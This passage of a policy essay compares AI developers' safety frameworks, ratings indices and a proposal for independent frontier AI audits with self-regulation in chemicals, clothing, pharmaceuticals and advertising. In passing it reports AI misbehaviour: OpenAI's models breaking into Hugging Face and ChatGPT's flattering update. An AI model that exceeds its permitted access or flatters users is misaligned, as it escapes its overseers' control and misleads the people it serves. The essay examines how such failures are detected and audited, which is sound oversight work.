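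Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

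The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods and AI developers have had a few years. Stelling and colleagues therefore calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is a fairer measure of what companies could do now, because each commitment has already been made by at least one of them.

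The study is limited because it checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was. Scoring also required subjective judgement, and the benchmark came largely from SaferAI's own earlier work. But the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact mistake.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators, including benchmark results, dangerous-capability tests and protection for whistleblowers. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai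 and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Readers cannot check how individual experts graded, because the institute keeps that confidential. Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute more than safety. Companies earn credit on one for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could reasonably decline to sign that statement and still test its models well.

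Neither exercise could measure how companies behaved when unobserved. Anthropic came first in both, but when Stelling and colleagues published their scores, Anthropic's biological filters had been off on its contractors' platforms for months, which no framework would have revealed. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment shortly before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But it also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely, which suggests that a careful reading of public evidence can identify a weak point even if it cannot detect a failure.

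### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

Detecting such failures requires access to information that companies do not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims, roughly as accountants check financial statements. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. They would cover addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, as well as misuse, security and models' unintended behaviour. SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on catastrophes and largely leave out addiction and self-harm.

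The proposal has four levels of assurance, which describe how much an auditor verifies rather than takes on trust. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can comment mainly on a particular system. At level 2 they see more non-public information and look at the company as a whole. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and acknowledge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's Risk Report would presumably rank near the bottom of this scale, despite its blunt findings.

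Auditors could inspect the inside of a model, records of how the company trained it and used its computing power, and documents about safety decisions. They could also interview staff. They would state the conditions under which each conclusion held, and the conclusion would lapse if those conditions changed. That rule matters for models that developers update every few weeks, because a yearly audit like those the Digital Services Act requires could be out of date by the time it is read.

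To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and a job at a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of American public companies, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

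Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test AI models or could profit from demand for audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but it is a reason to look closely at the objections.

### Objections to outside audits

Few people are qualified to audit AI developers, and many of them work for those developers. The EU Code's exemption for developers that cannot find an evaluator suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. But Stelling and colleagues found only twelve companies with published frameworks, so a few good teams could cover the leading developers. The UK AI Security Institute has also shown that a government can recruit people able to test the most advanced models. Expanding the pool of auditors too fast would be a mistake, because an unqualified auditor can give a company a clean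 report it does not deserve.

Security is a serious concern, since anyone with access to a model's internals could steal or leak them, and a few of Anthropic's contractors misused even their more limited access. But an audit team would be far smaller than the contractor workforce and could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security specialists hired to attack their systems. These outsiders may not see anything as easy to copy and as dangerous as an unrestricted model, so the comparison is encouraging but not conclusive.

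Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter safety requirements could become a "moat" that protects large developers from smaller ones. Kimura was discussing OpenAI's proposals for SB 53, but the same argument applies to audits. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.025% from one that earns $20 billion. An audit rule that copied SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt companies below it, and lawmakers could start with a narrower audit for those just above it.

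Critics can also argue that auditors have no agreed standard to apply, which is largely true of the hardest questions, such as how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. Consistent with this, Stelling and colleagues found that even a company that copied every best practice would score only 39% for analysing risks, compared with 75% for governance. But auditors could check many useful things without a mature theory of risk, such as whether the filters are running on every platform, whether the company ran the tests it described, and whether it counted survey answers correctly.

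The most worrying objection is that auditors could be captured by their clients. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers can now substantially influence when any assessment using their private information happens, what it covers and whether it is published. An auditor with four large clients would lose a quarter of its business by offending one of them, whereas a team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year and so would depend less on each. Disclosure and waiting periods would help a little, but developers would still be paying their own auditors. The proposal calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and an appendix discusses some alternatives and the risks of letting the audited company pay. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors were paid from a central fund and assigned to plants at random, and some of their measurements were repeated. Random assignment would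 be difficult with only a handful of qualified teams, but developers could pay into a common fund now, and a second team could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests.

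## What the cases share and where they differ

The proposal to pay AI auditors from a common fund draws on an experiment with Indian factories, which differ from AI developers in almost every way. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Who chose the indicator | Who scored it | Who chose and paid the checker | Response fixed in advance? | Who could rewrite the rule | What acting would have cost | How outsiders learned the result |
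|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson and the Kermit pharmacy | McKesson | McKesson | No hired checker; the DEA received sales data | Partly, through monthly limits | McKesson | A large customer | Congressional inquiry |
| Gujarat audits, old rules | The state | The auditor | The plant | No | The court and the regulator | Future fees for the auditor, a clean-up for the plant | Researchers' repeat measurements |
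| Gujarat audits, new rules | The state | The auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor; a central pool paid | No | The researchers and the regulator | A clean-up for the plant | Researchers' repeat measurements |
| Social audits at Rana Plaza | Brands and audit schemes | Auditing firms | Brands or suppliers | Not for structural faults | Brands and audit schemes | Repairs or a lost supplier | The building's collapse |
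| Bangladesh Accord | Brands and unions | An independent inspector | A joint committee chose; brands paid | Yes: repair or lose orders | Brands and unions together | Repairs, sometimes closure | Published inspection reports |
| BP's production pledge | BP | BP | No hired checker; investors could follow output | Yes: a 40% cut by 2030 | BP's board | A million barrels a day | BP's announcements |
| Fraudulent ads at Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta, for one internal report | Yes: a ban at 95% | Meta | Nearly $8 billion a year for full verification | Reuters' articles on internal documents |
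| TikTok's feed | TikTok, within EU categories | TikTok | TikTok | No | TikTok | Viewing time and advertising income | Published assessment, then lawsuits |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | OpenAI | OpenAI and its users | No outside checker reported | No | OpenAI | A late update, fewer return visits | Users' complaints |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic chose METR | Yes | Anthropic | Very little | System card and METR's review |
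| OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | The British government, after release | Partly | OpenAI | Four weeks and some computing power | OpenAI's announcements |

All the technology companies chose their own indicators, scored themselves and could change their own rules, although TikTok had to cover the risks listed in EU law. OpenAI held Astra back, while Meta put off checking the identity of all its advertisers. One likely reason for the difference is cost, since OpenAI kept selling its other models during the delay and Meta expected to lose billions if it made the checks. Comparing these two companies cannot show whether cost was the reason, because they also faced different dangers and different publicity. The American chemical industry offers a better comparison, because the same companies promised under the same programme to reduce one harm that was cheap to prevent and another that was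 expensive.

### Pollution and accidents under Responsible Care

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Each company chose its own targets, scored its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

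King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using federally required reports of toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

The companies that joined the programme were dirtier than average for their line of business, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but the faster decline after 1990 came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that membership hid careless companies, because outsiders couldn't tell them from careful ones.

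It is not clear that the programme did harm. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. But there was no sign of a benefit in either analysis.

Later researchers questioned the method more than the conclusion. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* points out that the second analysis depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. That analysis also used unreliable output figures. A plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

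A harder problem is that companies decide for themselves whether to join. If those that struggle most to cut pollution are the keenest to join, the programme will look worse than it is. To get around this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for influences on a company's decision that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, so all its plants are more likely to become members, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. Any change in Louisiana should then reflect the programme. (The method would mislead if Dow responded by moving its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana.)

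The published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimates that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than three years of reductions. The working paper found smaller increases, of 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

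The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. The researchers think the results differ because of who pays for the harm. A company that prevents an explosion saves on damage, liability and insurance, and often needs only closer attention from its managers. Cutting emissions usually requires new equipment, and may earn the company nothing if the chemical is unregulated. In the earlier model's terms, *L* was large for accidents and small for pollution.

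This explanation fits the other cases well, but the accident result is less certain than the 69% figure suggests. It is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally require. Members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimated benefit comes from a calculation that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. That is possible, since hazardous businesses were more likely to join, but the estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction. Matching members with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

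When the pollution findings attracted attention in 2002, the industry association replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The association also required outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after this change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

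The reason may be what the certifiers examined. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft of the emissions study, the certifiers checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not that its plants emitted less. A plant could therefore pass while still polluting heavily. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024). It reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017 and that their hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, while 14% more facilities reported such pollutants. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of either change is due to the programme.

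King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where the political scientist Joseph Rees judged self-regulation highly successful. The nuclear operators' association twice passed its own assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But nuclear power involved fewer companies, and they hardly competed with one another, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain that success.

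### When self-reporting goes with real improvement

Signing a code costs a company little, whereas reporting its own violation to a regulator could bring a fine. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has encouraged such reports through its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for companies that promptly disclose a violation, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007).

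Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, who later worked on the study of clothing audits, found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that facilities which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Regulators had shifted inspections away from these facilities, and the improvement suggests that this was reasonable on average. But a 2008 version of the paper, which measured abnormal releases of toxic pollution, found a benefit among facilities with clean records and no evidence of one among those with a history of problems.

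*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on sites covered by the Clean Air Act to examine which facilities kept their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their word.

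The findings on inspections and threats are compatible because they concern different moments. A company that volunteers to police itself when nobody is threatening it is probably more willing to change, and later inspections make it harder to neglect that promise. Self-policing worked worst for companies with bad records, which are the ones a regulator most needs to change. The studies are also observational, so a company might have disclosed a violation because its managers had already decided to improve.

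Companies may also choose to disclose mainly their minor violations. *Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported ones were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. If disclosing minor violations leads to fewer inspections, a company with a serious violation has a reason to disclose minor ones. According to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*, the EPA's inspector general found in 2022 that the agency lacked adequate controls to ensure that it screened these disclosures effectively.

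### Testing the features one at a time

The evidence is strongest for independently assigned checkers. In a randomised experiment in Gujarat, false reports fell by 80%, though random assignment was only one of four changes. Statistics on clothing audits also support independence, but who paid had a much smaller effect. METR is a counterexample, because it was blunt even though Anthropic chose it and could have vetoed its review. However, this is only one case, and Anthropic can choose a different reviewer next time. Statistical evidence on Responsible Care's certifiers shows that an outside checker may achieve little if the check leaves out the harm itself.

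The cases give mixed evidence on whether fixing the response in advance works, and nearly all of that evidence is anecdotal. The Bangladesh Accord supports it, because factories corrected most of the hazards its inspectors found, although no comparison group shows how many they would have corrected anyway. BP fixed its response in advance and then withdrew it. Meta set its 95% rule in advance, and the rule protected revenue. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to. A fixed response seems to be worth having when someone outside the company has to agree to any change, as BP's shareholders had to for its disclosure duties.

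The evidence for giving the decision to someone without a revenue target is also anecdotal. The Accord's independent inspector published findings that were expensive for brands and factories, while Meta's enforcement staff checked with colleagues responsible for advertising growth before proposing which accounts to close. But the DEA had no revenue at stake in West Virginia and made little use of the wholesalers' sales data, and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review by August 2026. Removing the conflict of interest does not ensure that the decision-maker has the staff or the inclination to act. A company can also act while the conflict remains, as OpenAI's leaders did when they delayed Astra.

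Access to raw evidence clearly helps outsiders find errors. The Gujarat experiment supports this, because the colleges took their own readings instead of relying on the auditors' reports, though again this was one of four changes. METR could find the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey only because it had the questionnaire. The main counterexample is Meta, which had better evidence about its scam ads than any outsider and still held back. Access is also less useful if the company can tidy up what outsiders will see, as Meta did with its Ad Library in Japan.

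Meta's rush to verify advertisers in Taiwan is a clear example of a company responding to penalties larger than its gain. In Gujarat, pollution fell mainly at the worst plants, where the regulator was most likely to threaten closure. That pattern comes from an experiment, but the experiment did not assign penalties at random. In their statistical analysis, Short and Toffel also found that close inspection matters and that promises made under an explicit threat are less reliable.

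The EU's experience with Meta counts against relying on a large maximum fine, since the Commission thought the risk from scam ads had barely changed despite the threat of one. A possible fine of $12 billion outweighs the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from its riskiest scam ads only if the chance of paying it in full is above

7/12 ≈ 58%.

A company that puts the chance of a penalty at 5% will treat the fine as an expected cost of $600 million. Raising that chance may therefore do more than raising the maximum fine.

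Protected routes for insiders have the least evidence of the six, and none of it is experimental or statistical. Employees' accounts to The New York Times of ChatGPT's flattering update show that insiders can know much that an official post-mortem leaves out. But because they spoke to journalists, this is better evidence for letting staff speak than for any particular legal channel. OpenAI's testers had also voiced their unease internally before the launch, and the company went ahead anyway. A reporting channel could not have exposed Anthropic's missing biological filters while no one there had noticed their absence. California's protections for AI staff took effect in January 2026, which is too recent for a study of their effects.

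### Readings that can be repeated and harms that happen once

An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again two weeks later, and if the second reading is three times the first, the auditor has to explain the difference. Predictions about people's behaviour are often nearly as easy to check. Meta, for example, could compare its forecast of how few teenagers would use its break tool with the number who did.

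Some judgements about AI are of this kind. The UK institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra against the same simulated network 12 times, and another laboratory with the same access could do so again. Whether a model's release will lead to a catastrophe is a different sort of question. Suppose a developer puts the chance at 1% per release when it is really 5%. After 20 releases, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is still

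0.95^20 ≈ 36%,

so a clean record would tell outsiders little about which figure was right. It would take 59 releases before the chance of at least one catastrophe reached 95%, and by then the lesson would have come too late. An auditor can check the reasoning and the tests behind such a forecast, but Gujarat's method of paying people for accuracy would not work for the forecast itself.

The chemical industry has a milder version of this problem because serious accidents are rare. The accident study recorded 304 of them in 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year), or about one per plant every 78 years, so no manager could judge a plant's safety from its own accident record. Researchers could estimate the rate only because they had data from thousands of roughly similar plants. Pooling data this way would be harder for AI, because there are few leading developers and their models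 change every few months.

How soon a harm appears matters as well as how often it occurs. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery at once, so OpenAI could correct it quickly. Damage from heavy use of an app may take months or years to appear, and by then it is hard to separate from the effects of everything else in a teenager's life. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for far longer than any chief executive stays in the job. For these slower harms, a company needs to track an early indicator, such as app use after midnight, before anyone has proved how much damage it signals.

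Waiting for proof is even worse when the harm may come only once, as with the collapse of Rana Plaza. A company facing such a risk should act when it cannot rule the danger out, as OpenAI did with Astra. The same standard would be too strict for advertising, where Meta could correct a mistaken ban by reinstating the account. How much evidence a company should demand before acting therefore depends partly on whether it could undo the mistake.

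### Why known failures are a skewed sample

Most of the cases in the table became known because something went wrong or because a company wanted to announce what it had done. Congress investigated the opioid wholesalers after the damage was clear, and Reuters would have had no reason to write at length about a company that quietly removed its fraudulent advertisers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publicised their own restraint. The table largely lacks ordinary assessments, in which a company found a moderate problem and dealt with it adequately.

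The distortion can be large. Suppose that 20 out of 100 company assessments are badly biased, and that outsiders eventually learn the details of half of those but only one in 20 of the sound ones. They will then have 10 biased assessments and 4 sound ones to study, so 71% of their cases will be biased, compared with 20% of all assessments. For this reason, the cases in the table are useful for studying how an assessment goes wrong but not for estimating how often it happens.

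Openness also makes a company look worse. If two developers each have 20 serious failures, and one discloses 10 while the other discloses 2, a simple count makes the more open developer appear five times as dangerous. A regulator that punished disclosed failures without looking for hidden ones would encourage companies to disclose less.

The evidence on Responsible Care largely avoids this bias, because federal law required emissions reports from nearly all sizeable chemical plants, whether or not they had caused a scandal. The plants wrote those reports themselves, so the data are imperfect. King and Lenox noted that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". The Gujarat researchers came closest to a full picture, because they rechecked a sample of plants without waiting for a scandal. An AI regulator could similarly choose some safety assessments at random for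 a full check, including those of companies with no known problems.
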